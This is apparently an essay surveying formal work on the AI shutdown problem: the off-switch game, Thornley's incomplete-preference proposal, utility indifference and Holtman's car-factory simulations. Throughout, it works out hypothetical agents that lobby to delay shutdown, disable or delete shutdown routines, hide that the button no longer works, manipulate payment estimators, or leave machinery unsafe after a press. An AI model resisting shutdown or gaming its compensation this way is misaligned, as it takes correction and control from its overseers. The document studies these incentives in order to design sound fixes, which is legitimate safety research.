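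Perfect human rationality isn't enough either if the AI knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to such cases and finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. Surprisingly, letting the two communicate a little can make the AI defer less often.

Thorstad is more optimistic and thinks belief updating explains much of the change in preference in these cases. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent that would prefer to stay on may change its mind when someone urgently asks it to shut down, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic.

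The arithmetic supports Thorstad when the stakes are high. If the robot is still 95% sure of the +10, but the possible loss is 200 instead of 20, acting now gives −0.5 and waiting gives 9.5 − 19.5e. Waiting is then better than switching off unless the human errs almost half the time, so a robot that takes possible disaster seriously will defer to a very unreliable supervisor.

But the robot has to see the outcome as a disaster. Neth imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people will approve, it goes ahead without asking. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the correct utility function. Once human signals can mislead, they have to give the robot sensible initial beliefs about what people want, and Neth thinks this is presumably just as hard. Thorstad mentions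 Neth's paper only in passing, but Thorstad's defence does shift some of the burden to anyone who expects an agent to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. They have to explain why the agent's beliefs or concerns would be so badly off.

### Fully updated deference

If the robot's beliefs are sensible and the human is fairly reliable, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but the human may not keep that advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which produced the off-switch game. In a comic version, an AI programmed to optimise people's preferences decides to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't quite sure what that colour is. It has a reason to consult people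 about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips.

An agent can learn about human preferences by watching people, as well as by letting them switch it off. Eventually it will have learned everything it thinks it can, and a press of the shutdown button will give it no new information. It will then behave like an agent with a fixed utility function and have the usual reasons to stay on. If it can predict this, it may also have a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it is still running when it has finished learning.

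Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. In their model, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective. They note that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. For the earlier robot that is 60% sure, with a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. If the robot could instead disable the switch and find out for certain what its action is worth, losing 0.5 in the process, its expected value would be 5.5.

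It is hard to block this by making the robot believe that it can't learn from human behaviour. The robot defers because it thinks people tend to act on their real preferences, which implies that it can learn about those preferences from what people do. If it stopped believing this, a button press would be no more informative to it than a lightning strike, and it would lose its reason to defer.

The value of information gives an agent a reason to defer only while it thinks it has something to learn from us, which is weaker than corrigibility. A defender can reply that full updating is harmless if the robot ends up with the right answer, because a robot that knew what people wanted would not need their corrections. That is fair, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot has ended up with the wrong answer, perhaps because its designers left the right one out of the possibilities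 it considers. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would accept correction even then.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley starts from the opposite end and asks what agents would do about a shutdown button whatever their goals are. By the theorem mentioned earlier, an agent that meets six conditions will interfere with the button whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. As Thorstad restates them, the conditions are:

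1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
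6. It doesn't care about attempts to manipulate the button as such, only about what results from them.

Only the sixth mentions the button, and Thorstad expects some agents to violate it. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may object to blocking the button after someone has asked it to shut down, even if the results are otherwise the same. Thornley argues that training an aversion to manipulating the button would be difficult.

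Thornley proposes to drop completeness, the axiom that of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Completeness isn't among the six, but a later theorem assumes it. The first theorem applies only if the agent has a preference between being shut down and carrying on, and the later one shows that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

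To see why completeness matters, imagine an agent that earns money for its user and will be shut down after either one day or two. A useful agent prefers earning £20 over two days to earning £19 over two days. Suppose it also has no preference between earning £19 over two days and earning £10 in one. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between these two options, so it must prefer £20 over two days to £10 in one, which gives it a reason to prevent a one-day shutdown. The designers could instead make it indifferent between £20 over two days and £10 in one, but then it would prefer £10 in one day to £19 over two, and would have a reason to cause the one-day shutdown when the alternative was £19.

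An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer the £20 to the £19 but have no preference between the £10 and either of them, which is called a preferential gap. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that we need agents with such a gap. If an agent won't give up anything to cause or prevent a press, but will give up something for a better outcome with or without a press, no complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes can describe its behaviour. Utility indifference avoids this difficulty by recalculating the value of a press for each first action instead of using one fixed ranking.

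### POST and Neutrality

Thornley proposes a condition called Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible history of the agent from start to shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but a gap, meaning no preference, between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

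POST is about trajectories, but an agent deciding what to do about a button usually has to choose between gambles. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or pay £1 to block it.

| Option | Earnings if shut down after day 1 | Earnings if shut down after day 2 | Chance of shutdown after day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | £10 | £20 | 0.5 |
| Block the button | £9 | £19 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises its expected earnings will block the button, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, while leaving it alone gives only 15. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Leaving the button alone earns £1 more if the shutdown comes after day 1 and £1 more if it comes after day 2, so the agent leaves it alone. The probabilities in the last column don't come into it. This is what Neutrality means here: the agent won't pay to shift probability between different lengths. (Experimenters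 in this line of work also use the name for a score of how evenly an agent randomises over lengths, which is a different thing.)

Getting from POST to Neutrality takes another premise. In comments on the same post, Thornley describes it as a hypothesis that certain features of human preference will also go together in artificial agents. People who choose arbitrarily between two things generally won't pay to swap one for the other, and Thornley expects the same of an agent trained to choose at random between lengths. This premise doesn't involve the button, and researchers can test it.

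Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better if the history is short and the other is better if it is long. Thornley derives a stronger condition for these cases, Neutrality+, from POST and some further requirements. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves as if it were certain that nothing it did could affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

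Hudson objects that an agent like this treats very small probabilities of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose someone has pressed the shutdown button, and the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving to a second day. It can finish its work tidily, which earns £10 if it stops now and £20 if it survives, or prepare for the second day, which earns £6 if it stops now and £27 if it survives. With the real probabilities, finishing tidily is worth about £10.01 and preparing about £6.02. But if the agent gives equal weight to stopping and surviving, finishing tidily scores 15 and preparing scores 16.5. So it prepares, giving up an almost certain £4 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning £7 more.

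The agent in this example isn't trying to survive, since preparing doesn't change its chance of being shut down. But people who press a shutdown button don't want the agent to spend its last hours on plans for the next day. The agent also behaves much like one using the fixed weights that Arbital called a hack. The first test still distinguishes between the two, because Thornley derives the disregard for probability from conditions on the agent's preferences instead of writing it into the decision rule, but the derivation doesn't make the consequences less odd. Thorstad adds that an agent indifferent to a longer working life performs worse.

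### Is dropping an axiom a derivation or a hack?

It looks suspicious to start with a theory that forbids the behaviour you want and then delete the axiom responsible, because you could derive almost anything that way. The case for Thornley's proposal is much stronger if people had reasons to doubt the completeness axiom before anyone worried about shutdown buttons.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces the problem with completeness back to the beginnings of modern decision theory and lists several theorists who argue that rationality doesn't require it. One of them, Robert Aumann, wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) records. Everyday examples are persuasive too. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none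 when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

Benavoli and colleagues give another reason. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes complete preferences would treat this as human error, and in the off-switch game human error weakens the AI's reason to defer.

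The main argument for completeness is that agents without it are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off. Suppose an agent has the prospect of earning £20 over two days. Someone offers to exchange it for £10 in one day, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. They then offer £19 over two days for the £10, and it may accept again. It has lost £1 and gained nothing. An agent with complete preferences wouldn't accept both trades if, in either one, it preferred what it gave up to what it got.

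The usual reply is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. If it decides at the start never to end up with something worse than an option it could have kept, it will refuse the second trade after accepting the first. Some philosophers think this is irrational because the agent's choice between the £10 and the £19 then depends on what it used to have. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can.

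This answers the engineer, but it creates a problem for the first test. If designers may ignore what rationality requires, they can't also claim that their construction is principled because a theory of rationality supports it. They can use decision theory only as mathematics that shows which behaviour follows from which conditions. I think this is still useful, because deriving a behaviour shows everything it depends on, but it is weaker support than the off-switch game gets from Good's theorem.

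Sticking to a plan may also let the agent fill in the gaps in its preferences, which *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls trammelling. Suppose someone would press the button in 50 of 100 cases, and the agent would earn £19 in each of the other 50. The agent could cause a press in ten of the cases where nobody would have pressed, and prevent the press in ten of the cases where somebody would have, earning £20 each time it prevents one. There are still 50 presses, so the overall probability of a press hasn't changed. But the agent's average earnings without a press have risen to £19.20, and in 20 cases it has taken the decision about the button away from people.

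Thornley answers that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. Resisting shutdown uses time and energy. If it leaves the agent worse off at every length, as blocking the button did in the table, the agent already prefers not to resist. This seems right for the table. In the 100 cases, though, the manipulation brings in an extra 20p on average when there is no press, so whether Thornley's answer holds there depends on how much the manipulation costs. Thornley presents the claim that resistance won't benefit the agent as a hypothesis.

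Giving up Completeness may require giving up another axiom too. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, two plausible axioms, Independence and Negative Dominance, conflict. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Negative Dominance requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it also prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

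Neutrality+ appears to give up Independence. Under POST, an agent has no preference between £20 over two days and £10 in one. If we mix each option half and half with a gamble that earns nothing and is equally likely to last one day or two, the first mixture earns an average of £13.33 if it lasts two days and nothing if it lasts one. The second earns nothing if it lasts two days and an average of £6.67 if it lasts one. An agent that weights the two lengths equally will prefer the first mixture, despite having no preference between the original options. The paper itself favours rejecting Independence, which is a respectable position, but doing so goes beyond removing one questionable axiom.

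The designer also chooses which axiom to drop. Benavoli and colleagues solve their version of the shutdown problem by giving up the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. With ordinary numerical utilities, if obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100, a task worth 101 outweighs it. They instead use lexicographic utilities, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. They note that many ethical theories contain priorities of this kind. But the designer still has to rank the shutdown instruction first, and that premise gets a mark.

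The part of POST that puts the gaps between lengths fails this test. The old doubts about completeness make gaps permissible, but they don't suggest that an agent should be unable to compare a short history with a long one. Ordinary gaps also have limits. Someone with a gap between mint and pistachio ice cream would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it and they hated raisins. Under POST, no improvement to a history, however large, makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size, but someone who had never heard of the shutdown problem would have no reason to want gaps this large between histories of different lengths.

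It would be unfair to hold this against POST alone, because expected utility theory doesn't tell an agent what to want either. The naive combination of U_N and U_S passed the first test even though its designers put the button into the utility function by hand. Similarly, a theory that allows incomplete preferences lets designers decide where the gaps are. POST therefore passes, given two premises: that a capable agent can have incomplete preferences, and that it won't give anything up to switch between options when it prefers neither. Utility indifference does worse on this test because its compensation term depends on the agent's own expectations, so it isn't simply a preference about outcomes.

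### If the theory is wrong

A derivation supports a fix only for agents that fit the theory. Neth points out that nothing in current AI designs, such as the transformer architecture behind language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

Neth sees this as a dilemma for anyone who wants provably safe AI. Strong assumptions, such as a perfectly informative human and an agent certain to update correctly, lead to interesting theorems about agents that may never exist. Weak assumptions cover more of the agents we might build but let us prove very little about them. Neth allows that some assumptions in between may cover realistic agents and still lead to interesting theorems, but doubts that we know enough about future AI to find them.

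Passing this test is still useful because we then know what to check. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 95% sure of its plan will stop deferring to someone who makes the wrong decision more than about 9.5% of the time, and an engineer who relies on the game can try to measure both figures. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a patch when the only evidence for it is that it worked on the failure it was written for.

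## Second test: does the fix depend on hand-tuned compensation?

The second test concerns numbers included to make one incentive cancel another. Designers can choose such a number in advance, as they do with the value of shutdown in the naive combination of U_N and U_S. They can also give the agent a rule for computing it from its own expectations, as with the compensation term in utility indifference. The slides for an *off switch game lecture* put the question "How do we set the constants?" just before utility indifference, which the lecturer describes as a "dynamic adjustment". The off-switch game and POST use neither kind of compensation. The off-switch game does contain many numbers, such as the robot's 95% confidence in its plan, but these describe what the robot believes, and an engineer can try to check them.

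Whether a number is arbitrary is a separate question from how exact it has to be. The weight of 0.25 in the rule that Arbital called a hack was arbitrary, but any other weight below 1 would also have removed the agent's reason to interfere with the button. The value of shutdown in the naive combination is just as arbitrary, but it has to be almost exactly right.

### How exact a constant has to be

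In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 if no press followed. Manipulating the button lowered that value by 1 and moved the chance of a press by 0.4 in either direction. Let s be the value of shutdown. If the agent tries to prevent a press, it loses 1 in the 50% of cases where nobody would have pressed anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.5. In another 40% of cases it averts a press and gets 9 instead of s, which is an expected gain of 0.4 × (9 − s). The gain is larger than the loss when s is below 9 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75. Causing a press reverses the gain, so 0.4 × (s − 9) has to be more than 0.5, which means s has to be above 10.25.

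If the agent loses k instead of 1 by manipulating the button, the two limits are 10 − k − 1.25k and 10 − k + 1.25k, so the safe range is 2.5k wide. The last column of the table is for an agent with full control of the button, meaning it can set the chance of a press to 0 or 1.

| Cost of manipulation | Safe values for shutdown | Safe values under full control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 | 8 to 10 |
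| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 | 9.8 to 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 | 9.98 to 10 |

If the agent has full control over the shutdown button, the upper limit is 10 regardless of the penalty for manipulation. The penalty applies only if the button isn't pressed, so an agent that is certain to cause a press never incurs it. If the designer then sets the value of shutdown even slightly too high, the agent will seek its own shutdown.

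The less the agent gives up by manipulating its programmers, the more both ranges narrow toward 10, which is what it could get without a press. Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. Thornley calls the target a knife edge and thinks we will rarely hit it. We should also expect the agents that most need an off switch to give up very little, as when a system can talk its programmers out of pressing the button with one well-chosen sentence.

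The safe range also moves when the agent's prospects change, as they did when the agent in the earlier example came into money.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates the same problem. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars and use the rest of its effort to lobby people to press a button earlier or later. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent lobbies to delay the press because running the factory is less rewarding afterwards.

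Holtman then tried to remove this incentive by changing what an electric car is worth after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Holtman tried values half a point apart, and only 2.0 stopped the lobbying. A value very close to 2.0 would probably work too, since the agent gives up a petrol car for each step of lobbying. The designers have to find this value before they start the agent, because if they wait until someone presses the button, the agent can lobby them about the value too.

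### Letting the agent do the calculation

It would be better for the agent to work out the right value itself, but doing this once isn't enough. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI imagines a computer scientist who proposes scaling the two utility functions so that the AI expects the same utility from both. MIRI replies that this would work only for a moment, because the first setback would give the AI a reason to press the button.

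One reader responded with an example in which the calculation happens when the button is pressed. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will get £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice is also walking around, carrying a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, including Bob, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. The device also records his location and adjusts his reward by the difference between the two expected journey times. If Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

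Suppose someone presses the button at 10 p.m. Without the press, Bob would have reached the bridge at 10:20 and earned £100. Now he will reach the cathedral at 10:30 and earn £90, plus the £10 adjustment. If he had been closer to the cathedral, the device would have deducted money instead. Either way he expects to earn the same as he would have without the press, so he has no reason to press the button, hide from Alice or argue with her. This holds even if traffic doubles his journey to the bridge, because the device uses the longer time.

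Bob also has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose that before setting off he could have chosen a route that would now leave him 21 minutes from both places. With no adjustment and an even chance of a press, this route is better because it earns £99 either way, while the direct route earns £100 without a press and £90 with one. With the adjustment, the direct route earns £100 either way, so Bob won't give up even one minute to be ready for the cathedral. When Alice does press the button, he arrives nine minutes later than he could have. If she wanted him there urgently, the same payment that keeps him away from the button has caused a real loss.

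The reader thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching goals, and added that the button doesn't need magical powers of calculation. Bob's contract could specify the payment for every time and place from the start, or an actuary could work it out afterwards. The designer can therefore choose a rule without having to know in advance where Bob will be.

### Armstrong's three goals

The reader later found that the idea closely resembled Armstrong's work. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) distinguishes three purposes of Armstrong's methods. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability. His 2010 scheme with the explosives had this goal.

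The second goal is effective disbelief, in which the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. If the agent can't influence the event, the designer can achieve this by assigning the same value to every outcome in which the event occurs, and any value will do. The agent's choices then affect the value it gets only if the event doesn't occur, so it plans for that case. The exact value matters when the agent can influence the event, as it usually can with a shutdown button.

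The third goal is a seamless transition from one reward function to another, where the agent acts as though it didn't see the change coming. Bob behaves this way. The agent has to estimate how much it would have earned under the old rewards and how much it can earn under the new ones, and receives the difference when the change happens. It doesn't have to know why its programmers want to change its goals, or whether they are right to. According to *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, these methods work even when people don't otherwise fully understand what the agent's reward implies. That is a large advantage over using a constant, which requires knowing how much the agent expects to get.

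### Holtman's cancelling term

Holtman applies the idea to the car factory by giving the agent a one-time reward when someone presses the button. This extra reward equals the value of carrying on from the agent's present situation under the old rewards, minus the value of carrying on from there under the new ones. With ten steps left, and ignoring the discount Holtman applies to later rewards, petrol cars would have brought 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 under the old rewards and electric cars will bring 100 under the new ones, so the extra reward is 100. With five steps left, it would be 50. In the simulations, the agent with this extra reward stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown, including one at which one step of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

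The compensation term of Soares and colleagues, f(a1), compares the average case with a button press to the average case without one, and the agent may be able to influence which cases include a press. It can manage the news by arranging for a press whenever it has bad luck, which raises the average of the cases without a press and therefore the compensation. Holtman's term instead compares two futures that start from the same situation, so bad luck lowers both sides of the comparison.

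The agent must estimate how well its best plan would do under either set of rewards. Holtman's simulated agent does this perfectly, because it can run an exact copy of its world. Like Bob, it then ignores what it knows about the press. In one simulation it stops production during the sixth step to install a faster petrol line, although it can predict that the press will come before it has used the line.

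Holtman proves that before the press, the agent takes the same actions as an agent with only the old rewards, apart from one added penalty. After the press, it acts like an agent with only the new ones. The proofs assume three things:

1. In every situation, at least one of the agent's best actions leaves its reward function unaltered.
2. A reward function gives the same score whichever agent is using it.
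3. The rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function is inside the agent.

Holtman found that without the third assumption, the agent could inflate the payment by building a device that detects an agent with only the new rewards and sabotages it. The real agent keeps its combined reward function after the press, so it never triggers the device, but the payment calculation includes an imaginary agent that would. If the sabotage cut that agent's expected earnings from 100 to 0, the payment would rise from 100 to 200, and the real agent would collect 300 instead of 200. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives a more complicated payment that doesn't need the third assumption.

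The proofs also don't guarantee that the agent leaves the button alone. An agent with only the old rewards might have a separate reason to interfere with it, and the compensation doesn't remove that reason. Holtman tested this by letting the agent press or disable the button and varying how much this changed production in the same step. The agent left the button alone when interfering cut production by 1%, and interfered when doing so raised production by 1%. When interfering had no effect on production, the agent was equally willing to leave the button alone, press it or disable it.

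Holtman's answer is to make interference costly for the agent. For example, the agent could need a steady stream of permission messages from an operations centre, signed with a secret key, and treat their absence as a button press. To disable this button, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Holtman thinks such measures are usually not difficult to build, but the design then depends on the cost of interfering as well as the payment, and engineers have to keep that cost above zero.

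### What happens when the calculation is slightly off

In another simulation, Holtman reduced the payment to 90% of its correct size. The agent had also built a second petrol line, which would stop after the press. The two lines brought in 40 per step before the press, and electric cars brought in 10 per step afterwards. The full payment makes up the difference of 30, but 90% of it is only 27. The agent therefore lost 3 for each step the press came earlier (again ignoring the discount) and gave up one petrol car, worth 2, for each step of lobbying, so some lobbying returned. With only one line, the shortfall would have been 1 per step, and by the same arithmetic lobbying would not have been worthwhile. A computed payment has a safe range, as a constant does, and the width of that range again depends on how much the agent gives up by manipulating.

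The agent can be indifferent to the button even when its forecasts are wrong, because the payment uses the same expectations that determine its behaviour. If the factory agent thinks that carrying on is worth 200 when it is really worth 150, it expects 200 whether or not the button is pressed, so it is still indifferent. Holtman says the proofs carry over to an agent that is still learning about its world, provided its estimates are consistent enough.

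The compensation is wrong when the estimate used to set it differs from the one the agent uses to plan. If Bob knows a shortcut that gets him to the cathedral in 25 minutes, and the device still estimates 30, a press delays him by 5 minutes and pays him for 10. He will give up almost £5 to get the button pressed. A single AI may make both estimates in the same way, but it may also be able to change how it makes them. *Example of double indifference* describes an agent that can replace its way of estimating probabilities before someone changes its goal. Its old goal is worth 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and its new one is worth 1 if the coin lands tails. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the correct compensation is zero. If the agent first adopts an estimator that gives heads a probability of 0.9, and the compensation is calculated with that estimator, the agent receives 0.9 − 0.1 =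 0.8 instead.

### Is a computed term ad hoc?

The best argument for a computed compensation term is that nobody chooses its size. Suppose we want an expected utility maximiser to have no reason to prevent or cause a button press, however easy manipulation becomes. The safe range then shrinks to a single value, at which the agent expects exactly the same utility with a press as without one. Once we have U_N, U_S and a choice of which cases to compare, only one compensation term satisfies this condition. The number itself is therefore not ad hoc in Schindler's sense.

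The three goals in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* extend the device beyond shutdown. This is some evidence that it isn't ad hoc, on Leplin's view that an ad hoc hypothesis has no other applications. The device also has precedents outside AI. Companies sometimes promise executives a large payment if a takeover costs them their jobs, so that they won't block a good offer to protect their salaries. If the payment is too generous, the executives may start looking for a buyer.

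But the equation comes from the demand for neutrality, and nothing else in the theory needs that demand. Expected utility theory allows an agent to prefer any outcome to any other. Without the button, the term would have no purpose. The robot in the off-switch game welcomes a press from a reliable human because the press shows that its plan was bad, while Bob learns nothing from a press and doesn't mind it only because the term compensates him. Arbital also calls for an agent that wants to keep the switch working, but an agent that expects the same utility whether or not the switch is pressed has no reason to want that. The takeover payment is also a weak precedent. Companies have to pay executives because they can't choose what executives want, whereas an AI's designers are trying to choose what it wants.

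A defender could reply that neutrality is worth having for its own sake. We pay judges the same whichever side wins, and nobody considers this a patch, because the decision belongs to the court and the judge's income should have no bearing on it. Similarly, if the decision to stop an AI belongs to people, the AI's expected score should have no bearing on it. This is a respectable reason for neutrality, and it would make sense to someone who had never heard of the shutdown problem. But it is a principle about who should decide, and it doesn't explain why an agent would hold it. Utility indifference therefore passes the second test if we accept neutrality as a proper aim in itself. For someone who doesn't, the compensation term is still ad hoc, even though its size isn't chosen arbitrarily.

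### Finding hidden tuning

A construction with a computed term may still contain numbers that somebody picked. They are easy to miss when the main formula looks clean, so it is worth checking for each of these:

1. Weights. Does a number set how much one goal counts against another, or scale the compensation, like the 90% in Holtman's simulation?
2. Thresholds and penalties. Does the agent's behaviour change when some quantity crosses a line, and who drew the line?
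3. Baselines. What does the compensation compare the press with? It could be the average case without a press, the same situation without a press, or a press that failed to work.
4. Fixed probabilities. Does the agent use a probability that stays the same when its evidence changes?
5. Estimators. Whose expectations go into the calculation, and can the agent alter them?
6. Costs outside the formula. Does the result depend on interference with the button being expensive?

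For each number, the evaluator should find out what determines it, then change it slightly and see whether the agent's attitude to the button changes. A number that describes something, such as a robot's confidence in its plan, counts as hand-tuned only if the designers distort it, for example by exaggerating the robot's doubts to make it defer.

Holtman's full construction has two numbers of the kind described in the second item. With the payment alone, the agent won't give up even one car to protect the equipment it will need after the press. Holtman therefore subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with only the new rewards could expect to earn less than 5 from the present situation. The theory doesn't determine either number. They don't have to be exact, but they can't be arbitrarily large. Holtman warns that if a similar penalty for altering the reward function were too high, the agent would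 spend heavily on protecting itself against giant meteorites and pay off anyone who made a barely credible threat.

POST has no compensation to adjust. If an agent has a gap between £10 in one day and £20 over two, the £10 can become £11 without giving it a reason to cause or prevent a shutdown. But Neutrality+ tells the agent to ignore how likely each length is, so something else has to determine how much each length counts. In the example where the agent could finish its work tidily or prepare for a second day, I assumed equal weights, and it prepared. If the second day had a weight of 0.3, finishing tidily would score 13 and preparing 12.3, so it would do the former. The weight is therefore a fixed number of the sort in the fourth item. It affects how sensibly the agent works, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to touch the button, as long as doing so leaves it worse off at every length.

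## Third test: would the agent keep the fix if it could rewrite itself?

A fix works only while it stays in the agent. A capable agent may be able to edit its own code, write other programs and build machines. A feature is reflectively stable if an agent with these abilities would choose to keep it, both in itself and in whatever it builds.

The agent decides whether to rewrite itself the same way it makes any other choice. It predicts what would happen after the change and scores the result by its current goals. The goals it would have afterwards affect the prediction but not the score. This is why most goals are stable. An agent that wants paperclips predicts that it would make fewer of them if it wanted stamps instead, so it keeps its current goal.

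### Why a bolted-on routine gets deleted

Arbital compares three versions of a program. The first has a goal and code that suits the goal, so it has no reason to change. In the second, the programmers add a shutdown routine and leave the goal alone. Suppose this agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it runs to the end and 50 if someone presses the button halfway through, and the chance of a press is 0.2. If it keeps the routine, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 paperclips. If deleting the routine takes as much effort as making one paperclip, the agent expects 99 by deleting it. So it deletes the routine and may try to hide that the button no longer works.

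In the third version, the programmers change the goal so that the agent wants to shut down after a press, as in the naive combination of U_N and U_S. This agent would write the shutdown routine itself if it found that it didn't have one. The third test is whether agents built with other constructions would do the same.

### Adding two actions to the model

An evaluator can run the test by letting the agent in the three-step model rewrite itself without the fix or build a helper, choosing whether the helper obeys the button. For each option, the evaluator predicts what the rewritten agent or helper would do with and without a button press, scores the results by the present agent's utility function, and sees which option scores highest. Repeating the calculation with a small penalty for keeping the fix is also worthwhile, because an agent that is indifferent to the fix will drop it to avoid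 any penalty.

The model must also allow the agent's goals to change. Holtman criticises Soares and colleagues for using an agent whose utility function sits outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it. Such an agent has no reason to protect its goals, and Holtman thinks this partly explains the group's negative results. In Holtman's own model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent uses its current one to score what a successor with a different reward function would do.

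Armstrong and Orseau's results on agents that don't learn to avoid interruptions have a similar gap. Arbital points out that they considered only agents that cannot modify themselves, so their results don't show whether an agent would keep the fix if it could rewrite itself.

### Theorem 6

Soares and colleagues apply the test to utility indifference with an example in which the agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra work, which lowers the project's value under U_N from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips the work and someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running with nobody in charge, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S.

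The table adds the compensation term, which is U_N without a press minus U_S after one.

| The agent's choice | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the machinery obey | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Skip the work | 10 | −1,000 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 |

The agent skips the work of making the machinery obey because skipping it is worth 10, whether or not anyone presses the button, and doing it is worth 9.9. The disaster after a press doesn't count against this choice because the compensation grows by exactly as much as U_S falls. If U_S scored the runaway machinery at −1,000,000, the compensation would be 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10.

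Theorem 6 shows that this always happens. If one action is better under U_N and another is better under U_S, the agent takes the first, however small its advantage and however large the loss under U_S. The same holds when the agent rewrites its own code, so it won't preserve its ability to shut down if doing so is even slightly worse under U_N.

An agent with the naive combination does better here. If the chance of a press is 0.1, making the machinery obey is worth 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91 to it, and skipping the work is worth 9 − 100 = −91. It would do the extra work whenever the chance of a press was above about 1 in 10,000. So the term that stops the agent from manipulating the button also stops it from caring what its machinery does after a press. Soares and colleagues called this problem "fairly central to the balancing technique" and expected it to be harder to fix than managing the news.

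Holtman's criticism of their model doesn't defend utility indifference against the example, because the agent there only writes software for something else and never changes its own utility function.

### The dilemma of the recalculated offset

The compensation in Theorem 6 depends on the agent's first action. An alternative is to fix the amount before the agent acts. Arbital considers an offset equal to the most the agent could expect under U_N minus the most it could expect under U_S, recalculated as the agent acts. When an agent that makes a series of choices thinks about its future, it must then use either its current offset or the one it will calculate later. Arbital attributes to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein an argument that both options are bad.

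Suppose the agent uses today's offset for everything. In the construction example the offset is 10 − 0 = 10. Skipping the work now scores −990 after a press, so the agent makes the machinery obey. But suppose that tomorrow its prospects under U_N will be either 18 or 2, with equal probability. Its future self will recalculate the offset as 18 or 2 and be indifferent to the button in both cases. Today's agent still values a press at 10, so it would like its future self to prevent a press if the prospects are 18 and cause one if they are 2. That would give it 18 or 10, an average of 14, compared with an average of 10 if its future self left the button alone. If today's agent can rewrite itself, it has a reason to lock in the old offset, and the rewritten agent will manipulate the button.

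Alternatively, the agent could score each possible future with the offset it would have in that future. It would then agree with its later selves, but the result of Theorem 6 would apply again. Anything that lowers the utility the agent can expect under U_S raises the later offset by the same amount, so the agent behaves as though U_N were its whole utility function. Arbital concludes that such an agent won't retain a shutdown function if it can modify itself. It also argues that the formula should have looked suspicious from the start because it puts a minus sign in front of a utility function, which makes the offset larger when the agent does badly under U_S.

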